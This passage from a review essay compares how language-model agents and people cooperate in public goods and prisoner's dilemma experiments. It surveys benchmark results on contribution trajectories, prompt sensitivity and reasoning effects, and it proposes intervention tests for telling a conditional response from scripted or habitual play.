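The public goods game shows a similar contrast over time. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) introduces SILICA, a benchmark that tests twelve open-weight models on five kinds of game. One is the standard public goods game, repeated for ten rounds. Each model with complete data played it 30 times.

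The human reference figures are 50% of the endowment in the first round and 15% in the last. A model's average counted as equivalent only if its entire 90% confidence interval lay within 10 percentage points of the human figure. This test is stricter than finding no significant difference, because a real difference can easily go undetected in a small, noisy sample.

Eight of the eleven models with enough data passed the test in the first round, and none passed it in the last. Seven gave more at the end than at the start, three gave the same amount, and one gave less. The table shows some of these models, with their sizes in billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

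| Player | First round | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| Human reference | 50% | 15% |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 50% | 50% |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 50% | 99% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 55% | 97% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 54% | 78% |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 15% | 0% |
| Hand-coded conditional cooperator | 48% | 7% |

The largest Qwen3 was the only model whose contributions declined, but they started far too low to match people's. The 14-billion-parameter version gave half in both the first and last rounds of all 30 games. Its first-round match with people is poor evidence that it forms expectations as they do, because a player that always gives half would also match.

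The hand-coded player, which follows a rule based on the first Zurich experiment, serves as a control. Its cooperation declined much as people's does, so the simulated game allows a decline. A simple reinforcement learner's cooperation fell by only 3 percentage points. That learner came closer to human behavior in SILICA's repeated prisoner's dilemma, where it cooperated in 42% of rounds, within the 20% to 50% range that Bin Tareaf takes from human studies. None of the twelve language models fell within that range.

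Contributions can rise even when everyone cooperates conditionally. If everyone in a group gave about 8% more than they had just seen the others give, contributions would climb from 50% to 99% in nine steps, as Gemma's did. Gemma could be responding strongly to the group or raising its contributions regardless of what the others do. We can infer from the averages that its rule differs from people's, but not what the rule is.

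SILICA's version with punishment gives more direct evidence about responses. After each round, players could spend points to reduce one another's earnings. In human experiments, this option raises contributions. With language models, it lowered final contributions by up to 53 percentage points in four of the nine cases Bin Tareaf could compare. The models that spent the most on punishment also had the largest drops in contributions. Two Qwen3 models never punished anyone, and their contributions did not change.

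### A human-like slope without the decline

Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, measures the slope directly. This working draft uses one model family, Qwen 2.5, in sizes from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Teo told three of these models the average contribution of the other players, from 0 to 20 tokens in steps of 2, and recorded 20 replies at each value. The replies form something close to a contribution schedule.

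| Model size | Slope, depending on temperature |
|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0.12 to 0.23 |
| 7 billion | 0.25 to 0.34 |
| 32 billion | 0.47 to 0.70 |

These slopes are the best evidence here against the view that language models follow the wrong rule. The largest model's slopes are mostly within the range of 0.5 to 0.7 that Teo gives for human conditional cooperators. They are also fairly close to the Zurich students' average of 0.425, or about 0.55 without free riders.

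Yet when Teo's models played ten rounds, their contributions rose slightly on average at every model size, by between 0.13 and 0.24 tokens per round, while those of 96 people in St. Gallen fell by 0.91 tokens per round. Contributions declined under a few combinations of settings, all involving a 3-billion-parameter model with competitive instructions, but the steepest decline was 0.63 tokens per round.

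Teo concludes that a language model retrieves a fixed way of playing that it associates with the type of game, and does not revise its beliefs as the rounds go by. The slopes and trajectories allow another explanation. Suppose that each player gives *a* tokens plus *b* times what the others last gave. If *b* is below 1, contributions move towards

*a* / (1 − *b*)

With *b* = 0.55 and *a* = 6, this level is 13.3 tokens. A group that starts at 10 would rise to 11.5, 12.3 and 12.8 in the next three rounds, even though everyone updates after every round. The Zurich students' average schedule levels off much lower because its *a* is only about 1. The course of play depends on the height of the schedule as well as its slope, so a model can match the human slope and still produce rising contributions because it gives too much when others give little.

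The slopes and trajectories also come from different sets of simulations. The trajectory figures average over many settings, including versions of the models that were not trained to follow instructions, so they may not describe a player with a slope of 0.55.

Matching the average human slope also does not imply matching the human mix of players. Teo compared the distributions of contributions using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is the largest gap between two populations in the share of players who give a certain amount or less. The distance averaged between 0.40 and 0.52 for every model size, so at some level of giving, the simulated share typically differed from the human share by at least 40 percentage points. Raising the temperature spread the replies more widely around the model's usual answer but did not produce distinct free riders and matchers.

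### The end of the game and the next partner

People often contribute less in a known last round, when they can no longer influence what others will do. Teo's largest model gave 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game could continue indefinitely than when it had a known end. But when the instructions announced the last round, it still gave its usual amount at all but one temperature. Four of the five models tested by Pal and colleagues also cooperated in all ten rounds of a game with a known end. The fifth, GPT-5, defected in the last round of every game.

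The chance of future rounds had just as little effect on some models. When Pal and colleagues raised the probability that the game would end after each round from 1% to 50%, Claude's and Llama's rules stayed the same. GPT-5 and Gemini became less cooperative, as theory predicts and as people do in experiments.

Playing with the same partner again should also matter, because that partner can return a favour. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) compared five small models with people who had played 100 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. People cooperated 56.1% of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5% when partners changed. Qwen cooperated in every round of both versions. Gemma's rate fell from 93% to 88%, a much smaller drop than people's, and Llama cooperated more when partners changed.

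Microsoft's Phi cooperated 28.0% of the time with a fixed partner and 50.0% with changing ones. Its average of 39% was close to the human 42%, but unlike humans, it cooperated more when partners changed.

The experiment is weak evidence. Gao and Raffo ran each model once per condition and report no significance tests. Both players also had a memory when partners were fixed, but the measured model's opponent had none when partners changed. This difference, rather than the prospect of meeting again, may explain the change in the model's behaviour.

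The network study offers a better comparison, with mixed results. Reshuffling the neighbours lowered cooperation among people on both the lattice and the irregular network. It also lowered Llama 4's cooperation on the lattice, from 0.291 to 0.238, but raised it on the irregular network, from 0.314 to 0.361.

### When the order of two words matters

If a model's choices also depend on details that carry no information, a response rule measured with one version of the instructions may not hold for another. Bin Tareaf tested this by changing one feature of the instructions at a time.

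When the order of the two actions in the instructions was reversed, cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma fell from 85% to about 27% for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and from 94% to about 54% for Llama 3.1. In the public goods game, describing the player in a table instead of a sentence raised one Qwen2.5 model's contributions by 21 percentage points.

Changes of this kind had a significant effect in only 8 of 71 comparisons, compared with 56 of 111 when Bin Tareaf changed the content, for example by giving the player a selfish personality. The models thus responded mainly to meaning, but a researcher who uses a single version of the instructions cannot know whether another version with the same meaning would have given a different result. People may also react to the order of a list. SILICA takes its human figures from published experiments, so it cannot show that people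 would have been less affected by these changes.

### Telling calculation from memory

Bin Tareaf tested whether models repeat results from their training data by changing the payoffs so that the familiar behaviour no longer made sense. The tests used games other than the public goods game, so they give only indirect evidence about it.

In one version of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, cooperating earned a player more in every round, whatever the partner did. The largest Qwen3 model always cooperated in the first nine rounds but defected in 32% of final rounds. Last-round defection is a well-known result in ordinary dilemmas, but in this game it only lowered the model's own payoff. Three of the ten models Bin Tareaf could assess showed this last-round effect.

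Another test used the ultimatum game, in which one player offers the other a share of 100 points. If the second player rejects the offer, both normally get nothing. People often reject offers below about a third of the total. In an altered version, rejecting gave the second player 40 points, so that player did better by rejecting any offer below 40. Bin Tareaf presented each model with the same nine offers, from 10 to 50 points, 20 times each.

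Only one of the twelve models, a small version of DeepSeek's R1 trained to reason before answering, switched from rejecting to accepting at 40. Two others moved their threshold part of the way to 40, and two moved it in the wrong direction. The largest Qwen3 model rejected offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, giving up 7 and 3 points. It apparently adopted the human threshold instead of working out the right one. Another Qwen3 model accepted every offer, even 10 points when it could have had 40.

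An average rejection rate would have hidden all this because it does not show which offers a model rejected. The models' answers about whether they recognised the games also did not predict how they played.

The benchmark also included a naming game, in which 24 agents met in random pairs and tried to propose the same name from a list of ten. All the agents saw the list in the same order, and in five models, every one of the first 20 pairs agreed on the first name. Bin Tareaf first took this to mean that the models were recalling a convention and had no need to negotiate. When each agent got its own order, seven of eight models still always reached a convention, but took about 1.5 to 2.6 times as long. The immediate agreement had come from the shared order, and the agents did negotiate without it.

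Models may remember something about a game other than how people play it. Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, argues that in well-known games, language models retrieve the textbook solution and lack people's systematic departures from it. But most of the models in SILICA gave half or more in the public goods game, where the textbook solution is to give nothing, so they did not retrieve that solution.

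### How far the evidence reaches

These studies use different games, instructions and measures, and each finds behaviour that averages alone would have hidden, so one faulty set-up is unlikely to explain the pattern. But most of the models are small or old, and all date from 2025 or earlier. Bin Tareaf chose models that run on a single consumer graphics card, and Teo's all come from one family. Pal and colleagues tested the most capable models but did not compare them with a human data set of their own. Several of the papers are preprints, and SILICA and Teo's two papers each have a single author, so independent replication would be especially useful.

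The human data used for comparison are also narrow. SILICA sets the expected final contribution at 15%, a figure based mostly on students in rich countries. Contributions in the Honduran villages ended at about half the endowment, close to those of the Qwen3 model that gave half throughout. SILICA counts that model as a failure, but it would look like a success if judged against the villages. The seven models whose contributions rose would still have moved in the wrong direction.

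None of these researchers trained their models on human play or gave each agent a record of how a particular person had responded to others. Na and colleagues found that simulations with such records did much better. The mismatches are therefore evidence about models given the rules and perhaps a short character description, and they do not show that a language model cannot learn a human response rule.

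Size alone does not reliably make a model behave more like people. In Teo's draft, the slopes rose towards the human range as the models grew. But among the Qwen3 models in SILICA, last-round contributions fell from 100% in the two smallest to 50% in the next and 0% in the largest, which is below the human figure of 15%.

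## How much the result depends on the model, its reasoning and the prompt

Cera Palatsi and colleagues found a human-like pattern in a small Llama model after rewriting their instructions several times, while Bin Tareaf and Teo found that other models, given other instructions, did not follow the human course of play. If cooperation varies enough between models and prompts, both findings may be correct for the models and prompts tested, and there would be no single answer to how language models cooperate.

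### Twenty-five models in the same games

In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) compared 25 models from seven developers in 38 games. Ten of the games were about cooperation, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma and three of the public goods game. Most lasted ten rounds, and the players knew this. Average cooperation in these ten games ranged from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, but the models all did about equally well in coordination games.

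Affonso cites human averages of about 37% cooperation in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas and contributions of 37.7% of the endowment in public goods games. Thirteen models cooperated more than 37.7% of the time and twelve less. Six were within three percentage points of that figure, so a researcher who tries several models can easily find one with an average close to the human one.

Affonso concludes that a model's developer predicts its cooperation better than its size, generation or reasoning ability does. Affonso supports this with only an average and a range for each developer, without a formal test. The figures for individual models give the conclusion limited support. Developers account for about 40% of the variation among the 25 models' averages, but randomly chosen groups of the same sizes would account for 25% on average. Separating the nine models that Affonso calls frontier models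 from the other 16 accounts for 36%.

Models from the same developer can also differ widely, so one model's cooperation rate is a poor guide to its successor's. The four larger Claude models cooperated about 70% of the time, and the two versions of the smaller Claude Haiku about 40%. Cooperation rose from 8.3% to 56.8% between versions 2.0 and 3 of Google's Flash models, but fell from 50.3% to 1.5% between OpenAI's small models GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Nano.

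### When partners change the average

The comparison between frontier and smaller models has a further problem. The frontier models played only against programs with fixed strategies, such as tit-for-tat, whereas the smaller ones also played one another. A conditional cooperator's average depends on its partners, even if its response rule stays the same:

average = *s* × (rate after cooperation) + (1 − *s*) × (rate after defection)

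Here *s* is the share of rounds in which the partner had just cooperated, and the two rates are how often the model then cooperates.

For every model, Affonso reports how often it cooperated after its partner had cooperated and after its partner had defected. These rates were 92.8% and 4.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, and 68.5% and 5.1% for Claude Haiku. Opus's partners cooperated in 72% of rounds and Haiku's in only 50%, which gives overall cooperation rates of 68% for Opus and 37% for Haiku. With partners as cooperative as Opus's, Haiku would have reached 51%. Partners therefore account for about 14 of the 31 points between the two models, although Opus's own cooperation probably led its partners to cooperate more.

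Models with nearly the same average can also have different rules. The first four models in this table are all close to the human average:

| Model | Average cooperation | After partner cooperated | After partner defected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 38.5% | 62.9% | 5.6% |
| Ministral 14B | 37.5% | 48.3% | 24.1% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 36.6% | 50.7% | 22.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.7% | 62.8% | 0.4% |
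| Llama 3.3 | 19.9% | 14.3% | 22.2% |

Llama 3.3 was the only one of the 25 models that cooperated less often after its partner had cooperated than after its partner had not. The other 24 cooperated more often after their partner had cooperated, as human conditional cooperators do, but the increase ranged from 1 to 88 percentage points.

These rates are still a rough measure of the response rule. They pool all ten cooperation games, including one about whether to visit a bar that may be crowded, where doing what others do has little to do with cooperation. They also don't account for the model's own last move, so they cannot show moody conditional cooperation.

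The models' rules also differ in the last round. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 54% of the time in the ninth round and never in the tenth, while Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57% of the time in the tenth. Neither matches people, who typically cooperate between 10% and 20% of the time in the last round, according to Affonso.

### Does reasoning make models less generous?

Some recent models reason at length before they answer. They may give less if this reasoning leads to the conclusion that keeping their tokens earns more. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) tested this in a one-shot, four-player public goods game. Each player gave or kept all their tokens, and the marginal per-capita return was 0.5.

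OpenAI's GPT-4o gave in 96 of 100 trials when it answered directly. When Li and Shirado had it work through steps first, giving fell by about 60% with five or six steps and was 33% with fifteen. Asking it to reconsider its first decision had a similar effect. However, GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and in one example the last step was to consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest. The steps may therefore have given the model a selfish goal as well as more opportunity to think.

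Li and Shirado also compared ready-made models with and without reasoning. In 100 trials each, they gave as follows:

| Developer | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-4o and o1) | 96% | 20% |
| Google (Gemini 2.0 Flash and its Thinking version) | 100% | 2% |
| DeepSeek (V3 and R1) | 23% | 0% |
| Anthropic (Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking off and on) | 99% | 93% |

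The two models in each of the OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek pairs may also differ in training unrelated to reasoning. The Claude comparison isolates reasoning best because it uses one model with reasoning switched on or off, and it shows the smallest drop.

Reasoning also made little difference in Affonso's longer games. It changed Claude Haiku's cooperation from 39.8% to 39.3% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 28.5% to 26.5%, while DeepSeek's reasoning model cooperated slightly more than its ordinary one. This need not contradict the one-shot results. A player who thinks carefully about a single round will see that keeping everything pays best, but in a repeated game may see that cooperating leads others to cooperate.

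Li and Shirado compare their results with experiments by David Rand and colleagues, who found that people who decided faster gave more. Rand and colleagues concluded that people cooperate by intuition and become more selfish when they reflect, though other researchers dispute this interpretation. The comparison concerns average giving, so a model that gives less after reasoning may still respond to others in the same way as before.

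In Li and Shirado's repeated games, GPT-4o and o1 played ten rounds in groups of four, without knowing how long the game would last. Cooperation stayed very high in groups of only GPT-4o players and at around 20% in groups of only o1 players. In groups with two of each, GPT-4o's cooperation rate started at 95% and fell, while o1's started at 20% and rose, and the group's overall rate ended below 50%. Each model thus behaved differently with different partners, so whatever made o1 start lower did not stop it from responding to others.

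### Human contributions without human punishment

People often keep contributions high when they can punish free riders. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, gave language models this option in a 15-round public goods game. In each round, seven copies of a model each chose between a group with sanctions and a group without them, then decided how many of 20 tokens to put in their group's pool. Each pool grew by 60%, and the group's members shared it equally.

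Members of the group with sanctions received another 20 tokens that they could use to reward or punish each other. A reward cost one token and gave the recipient one token, while a punishment cost one token and took three from its target. The design follows Gürerk and colleagues' 2006 experiment with people.

| Players | Average contribution | Punishments per 100 rewards |
|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 166 |
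| Llama 3.3 | 18.71 | 6 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 14.88 | 50 |
| GPT-4o | 13.71 | 0 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 12.57 | 88 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning effort | 11.07 | 71 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning effort | 9.28 | 22 |
| o1-mini | 5.39 | 60 |

Llama 3.3 contributed as much as people but almost never punished. This difference would matter most if a free rider joined the group. Among people who punish, the free rider would lose three tokens for each punishment, but in a group that only rewards, they would just miss out on rewards.

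The reasoning models gave less than the ordinary ones. But within o3-mini, the only model tested at several levels of reasoning effort, contributions rose with effort. The high-effort result comes from a single run in which contributions swung up and down, so it may not replicate. Even so, these figures do not show that more reasoning always reduces giving.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues measured average contributions and how they changed over time, not how one player's contribution depended on the others'. For example, they describe o3-mini at low and medium reasoning effort as rigidly following a fixed strategy because it kept giving about 10 tokens. But copies of the model that matched each other's contributions exactly would also keep giving about 10 tokens if they all started there.

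### Recent models in one-shot dilemmas

The models that gave generously without reasoning in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested newer ones, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. They had the models play a prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game and the traveler's dilemma, in which each of two players gains by slightly undercutting the other's price. They told each model to earn as many points as possible for itself.

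In one-shot games, the recent models nearly always defected, whether or not they were reasoning models. The exception was the older GPT-4o, which cooperated about half the time, though it contributed in only about 20% of public goods games. Tewolde and colleagues therefore reject the idea that only reasoning models fail to cooperate. Gemini 3 Flash is the best evidence, because it defected even when it answered without any explanation. All the other models, including those not built for reasoning, wrote out their thinking before answering.

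A model told to maximise its own points is doing what it was asked when it defects in a one-shot dilemma. The result says more about how well recent models follow that instruction than about how they would treat others without it. The contrast with earlier results is still striking, as this table shows for models that appear in more than one study:

| Model | Li and Shirado | Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues | Tewolde and colleagues | Affonso |
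|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96% | 69% | About 20% | – |
| DeepSeek V3 | 23% | 72% | – | 31% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100% | – | – | 8% |
| Llama 3.3 | – | 94% | – | 20% |

(Affonso's figures are averages over all ten cooperation games, and the others are for public goods games.)

GPT-4o's giving was 96% in one experiment and 20% in another, although both used one-shot games with a return of 0.5. Step-by-step reasoning could explain much of the gap, since it reduced GPT-4o's giving to 33% in Li and Shirado's experiment. The instruction to maximise its own points could explain the rest, though the group size and the wording also differed.

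### What repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts changed

Tewolde and colleagues then added four arrangements that can make cooperation worthwhile even for a selfish player. In their prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators earn 2 points each and two defectors earn 1 each. If only one player defects, the defector earns 3 and the cooperator earns nothing.

- **Repetition.** The same players meet again with a probability of 80% after each round, so a game lasts five rounds on average. Against a partner who never forgives a defection, always cooperating earns 10 points on average, while always defecting earns 3 in the first round and 4 in the rest.
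- **Reputation.** Players get new partners each round and see what those partners did before. In a fuller version, they also see how their partners' earlier partners had behaved.
- **Mediator.** Players can let a mediator choose for them. Suppose it cooperates if both players use it and otherwise defects. A player then loses nothing by using it, because it cooperates only when the other player is sure to do the same.
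- **Contract.** Players can agree on payments that depend on what they do. If anyone who defects against a cooperator must pay the cooperator 2 points, defecting earns 1 instead of 3, and cooperation pays better whatever the other player does.

The models themselves proposed the mediators and contracts and voted on them. Tewolde and colleagues rescaled the payoffs from all four games so that 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. They also simulated a population in which models that earned more became more common.

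| Arrangement | Average payoff | Average payoff after successful models spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | – |
| Reputation, fuller version | 0.23 | – |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Not all of the higher payoffs come from conditional cooperation by the models. A suitable contract makes cooperation the better choice whatever the others do, and the mediator described above is itself a conditional cooperator, so a model only has to decide to use it. Repetition and reputation, however, work only if the models themselves respond to what others have done.

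When the models had reputation information, they defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners who had defected in the previous round. But they cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record yet. A human conditional cooperator would presumably cooperate more with a partner who had a good record.

Whether a game is repeated may also explain why some models look cooperative in one study and selfish in another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cooperated in the first round of every cooperation game in Affonso's comparison, but almost always defected in the one-shot games. A single rule, such as cooperating only when there will be later rounds, could produce both results.

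### Multiplying every payoff

A model can reasonably respond to repetition, because repetition changes what a player should do. Multiplying every payoff by the same number should not affect its play, since every comparison between choices stays the same. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) used this kind of scaling in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* to test how much models react to a strategically irrelevant change.

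Han and colleagues had pairs of copies of the same model play ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma set in a criminal interrogation. Each player received a penalty of 2 if both cooperated and 6 if both defected, while a lone defector received none and a lone cooperator received 10. They multiplied these penalties by ten numbers, from 0.01 to 1,000, and ran the game in English, French, Vietnamese, Chinese and Arabic, for a total of 10,000 games.

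| Model | Lowest cooperation at any scale | Highest cooperation at any scale |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% |
| Qwen3 235B | 40% | 49% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% |

Averaged over the five models, cooperation varied by only 15 percentage points, because changing the scale often raised cooperation in one model and lowered it in another. To separate such effects, Han and colleagues compared average cooperation across the 250 combinations of model, language and scale and examined what best explained the differences.

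Suppose that larger numbers raise one model's cooperation by 20 points and lower another's by 20. You could then predict whether cooperation would be high or low from the scale of the numbers and the model together, but not from the scale alone. Statisticians call the part of the effect that depends on the scale alone its main effect, and the part that depends on the combination of scale and model an interaction.

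Most of the variation came from differences between models and from how each model reacted to each language. The interaction between scale and model accounted for three times as much variation as scale alone. With Grok excluded, scale alone accounted for 0.9% of the variation, which could be due to chance. So there is no general rule that language models cooperate more, or less, when the numbers are larger.

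The effects of language are harder to interpret because the language versions also differed in meaning. The Chinese and Arabic instructions described the payoffs as penalties but told the player to maximise its reward. The models may also have interpreted the story differently. The instructions described half of the players as cooperative and half as selfish, and Qwen cooperated 7% of the time when described as cooperative and 80% when described as selfish. Han and colleagues suggest that Qwen took cooperation to mean helping the interrogators.

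The study measured changes in average cooperation well, but it is less informative about how the models respond to their partners' moves. For all five models, the model's own last move predicted its next move better than its partner's last move did. After a partner cooperated, four models were more likely to cooperate and Qwen was less likely to.

However, these figures combine players described as cooperative with players described as selfish, which can make a player's own last move look more important than it is. Suppose that half the players cooperate 80% of the time and half 7% of the time, and that each player chooses independently in every round. Players who have just cooperated would then cooperate again 74% of the time, compared with 20% for those who have just defected, even though no player's last move affects their next one.

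### How framing affects people

These results could mean that language models have no stable disposition to cooperate. Changing the instructions changes the cooperation rate, so any single rate reflects the prompt as much as the model. Alternatively, models may be like people, whose behaviour also depends on how an experimenter presents the game.

The way a problem is presented affects people's choices. People gave more in the "Teamwork Game" than in the otherwise identical "Taxation Game", and free riders gave less often when labels showed what each token earned. Han and colleagues note that people reverse some choices when they see a logically equivalent description of the problem.

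According to Han and colleagues, people usually react modestly to larger stakes, and their reactions tend to go in the same direction within a game. By contrast, Grok's cooperation varied by 64 percentage points, and different models often moved in opposite directions. People also react most clearly when the stakes are large relative to their income, whereas the models reacted most to very small numbers.

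The story about the interrogation stays the same when the penalties shrink, so a model that weighs both could reasonably give the story more weight. This does not explain the large changes Bin Tareaf found after only swapping the order of the two actions.

A change of frame can also leave people's contribution schedules unchanged. The word "teamwork", for example, may only raise what players expect from others. Something similar could happen in a language model, but none of these studies measured both a model's expectations and its contribution schedule under different frames.

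## Telling a conditional response from a copied average

Models and prompts differ so much that a researcher who tries enough combinations will probably find one whose agents cooperate about as much as people do. More data of the same kind may never show whether those agents also respond to others as people do. To find out, the researcher has to change something that agents with different rules would react to differently.

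### Three rules that leave the same record

In the earlier worked example, three players beside a free rider gave 10.8, 6.48 and 3.89 tokens in the first three rounds, because each gave 0.9 times the average it last saw the others give. Call these matching agents. At least two other kinds of agent would give exactly the same amounts:

- Scripted agents read their contributions off a fixed list that begins 10.8, 6.48, 3.89.
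- Self-copying agents start at 10.8 and then give 0.6 times their own last contribution.

Neither of these responds to the group. Watching for longer would not help, because the records can stay identical as long as the free rider gives nothing.

If the fourth player gives 20 tokens in the first round, each matching agent sees two contributions of 10.8 and one of 20, which average 13.87. It then gives 0.9 × 13.87 = 12.48 in the second round. The scripted and self-copying agents still give 6.48.

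To tell a self-copying agent from a scripted one, the researcher has to change the agent's own contribution. Suppose the group again includes the free rider, and the researcher replaces one agent's first choice with 20 tokens. In the next round, a self-copying agent gives 12 and a scripted agent gives 6.48. A matching agent also gives 6.48, because the others' contributions have not changed.

| Change in the first round | Matching agent gives next | Scripted agent gives next | Self-copying agent gives next |
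|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.48 | 6.48 | 6.48 |
| The fourth player gives 20 | 12.48 | 6.48 | 6.48 |
| The agent's own contribution becomes 20 | 6.48 | 6.48 | 12.00 |

Statisticians call this kind of deliberate change an intervention. In the original record, each agent's contributions always fell at the same time as the others' contributions, so no analysis of that record could show which mattered.

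### Accurate predictions from inertia

A model can also predict a player's next move accurately without knowing how the player responds to others. For example, when a matching agent plays with the free rider, you can predict each later contribution exactly by multiplying the agent's previous one by 0.6.

Engineers who train machines to imitate recorded behaviour call this the copycat problem. *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (2022) gives the example of a self-driving car that encounters a pedestrian. The human driver it learned from would brake at once, but the car tends to repeat its last action and brakes late or not at all. Its errors are low on both the training recordings and the recordings held back for testing, and the problem appears only when the car drives itself. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation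 Histories* (2020) found the same problem in several simulated control tasks.

*Social Experiments in the Mesoscale* had people play a prisoner's dilemma on a lattice, and between 25% and 45% of them almost always cooperated or almost always defected. In the human lattice data that Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues used, people defected 63% of the time, so a program that always predicted defection would be right that often without using any information about the neighbours.

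*Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (2025) describes one remedy, hiding the car's past positions in half of the training examples so that the network has to use other cues. Researchers could hide simulated players' own past contributions in the same way. But people do have habits, so a simulated player without any would be less like a person. It seems better to leave the past contributions in and test the trained player with an intervention.

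### Level, course and spread

Matching the average human contribution is the weakest evidence that an agent cooperates conditionally. In the standard game, a human-like group starts by giving about half of its tokens, but so does an agent that gives half whatever others do. Failing to match the average is also inconclusive, because an agent that starts too low might respond to others just as people do but expect them to give less.

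Contributions in a human-like group usually decline, though they declined much less in the Honduran villages than in Zurich. If a group's contributions rise, it has the wrong rule, expectations or mix of players, but the trajectory alone does not show which. If contributions fall as people's do, the players cannot all be giving a fixed amount every round, but they could still be scripted agents.

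Analyzing the trajectory more closely does not solve this problem. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues measured how much a change in cooperation in one round carried over into the next. On this measure, Llama 4 came closest to people on the irregular network, where the difference was 0.071, compared with 0.217 on the lattice. Yet on the irregular network, Llama 4's chance of cooperating again after it had cooperated differed from people's by an average of 32 percentage points.

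The spread across individuals is harder to match. In *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments* (Suri and Watts, 2011), roughly 70% of first-round contributions were either nothing or all 10 points. Copies of a model that all gave a middling amount would resemble few of these people. Agents that don't reproduce this spread are probably variations on one typical player, and any forecast based on them of how many people will free ride will be wrong. Even agents that do reproduce it could be a mixture of generous and selfish players who never react to anyone.

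### The contribution schedule

A full contribution schedule is the first of these tests to vary only what others give. In a human-like set of schedules, the average slope is roughly 0.4 to 0.5. More than half of the schedules rise as others give more, about a fifth stay at zero, and a few rise and then fall. A flat schedule above zero would mean that the agent is generous but does not respond to what others give. A slope of 1 in every schedule would mean that it responds more strictly than most people do.

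A language model that fills in the whole table in one reply may write a rising list because the numbers beside it rise. Asking about each row in a separate conversation avoids this but makes the task different from the one people had, so researchers should ideally collect both versions. They could also vary what the model gave in the previous round to test whether it follows the moody rule.

During a game, an agent might not follow the schedule it wrote in a table. Even people's schedules only moderately predicted how they played. A researcher therefore also needs to change the partners during a game.

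### A changed partner

Suri and Watts did this with people. They put 24 players on a network where each had five neighbours, and secretly replaced four of the players with programs that always gave everything or always gave nothing. In most networks, every person had exactly one program as a neighbour. People gave more on average when they were next to programs that gave everything and less when they were next to those that gave nothing, as conditional cooperators should.

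When Suri and Watts placed the generous programs in pairs, people with two of them as neighbours gave more than people with none but less than people with one. Suri and Watts suggest that too many reliable givers tempt people to free ride. The increase in giving was also limited to direct neighbours, and people two steps away from a generous program gave slightly less than people in the same positions had given in all-human games.

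Shirado and Christakis (2020), in *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*, found little benefit from generous partners. Groups of sixteen people played 30 rounds on a network in which they could sometimes change neighbours. In groups with no programs playing, cooperation fell from 65.1% to 36.4%. Giving each person one extra neighbour, a program that always cooperated, did not materially change the decline, and neither did adding programs that played tit-for-tat.

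In both experiments, about one neighbour in five was a program. A human-like agent should therefore give somewhat more next to a generous partner and somewhat less next to a stingy one, but one partner who always cooperates should not make it fully cooperative. An agent whose contributions don't change at all with its partners' behaviour is following a script or its own habits.

An agent can pass this test without using information about what others gave, because generous partners also raise its earnings. *Reinforcement Learning Explains Conditional Cooperation and Its Moody Cousin* shows this with simulated trial-and-error learners that are never given others' choices. With a suitable threshold for a satisfactory payoff, they still cooperated more when others did, including in a four-player public goods game with a return of 0.4. *Reinforcement learning accounts for moody conditional cooperation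 behavior* (Horita, Takezawa and colleagues, 2017) makes a similar case using experiments with people.

Adding a fee to the test would separate the two explanations. In the standard game, if the other three players raise their average contribution from 5 to 10 tokens, each player earns 6 tokens more. The researcher could charge the agent a fixed fee of 6 tokens in that round to keep its earnings the same. An agent that responds to contributions would still give more, while one that responds only to its earnings would not.

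### Cooperators placed among language models

In *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) varied who language models played with in 108 sessions of a public goods game. Each session had ten players. None, one or two of them were programs that always contributed everything they had, and the rest were copies of GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash or DeepSeek-V3. Players started with 10 tokens, and their earnings in each round became their endowment for the next. The pool was tripled and split equally, so each token contributed returned 0.3 tokens to every player.

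Hu and colleagues also varied two features of the game. The models saw what each player had given in half of the sessions and only the average in the other half. Half of the sessions had a known end after ten rounds, while in the others the instructions described the game as continuing indefinitely. The researchers ran three sessions for each combination of model, number of programs, information shown and type of ending. In every round, the models stated what they expected the others to give before choosing their own contribution.

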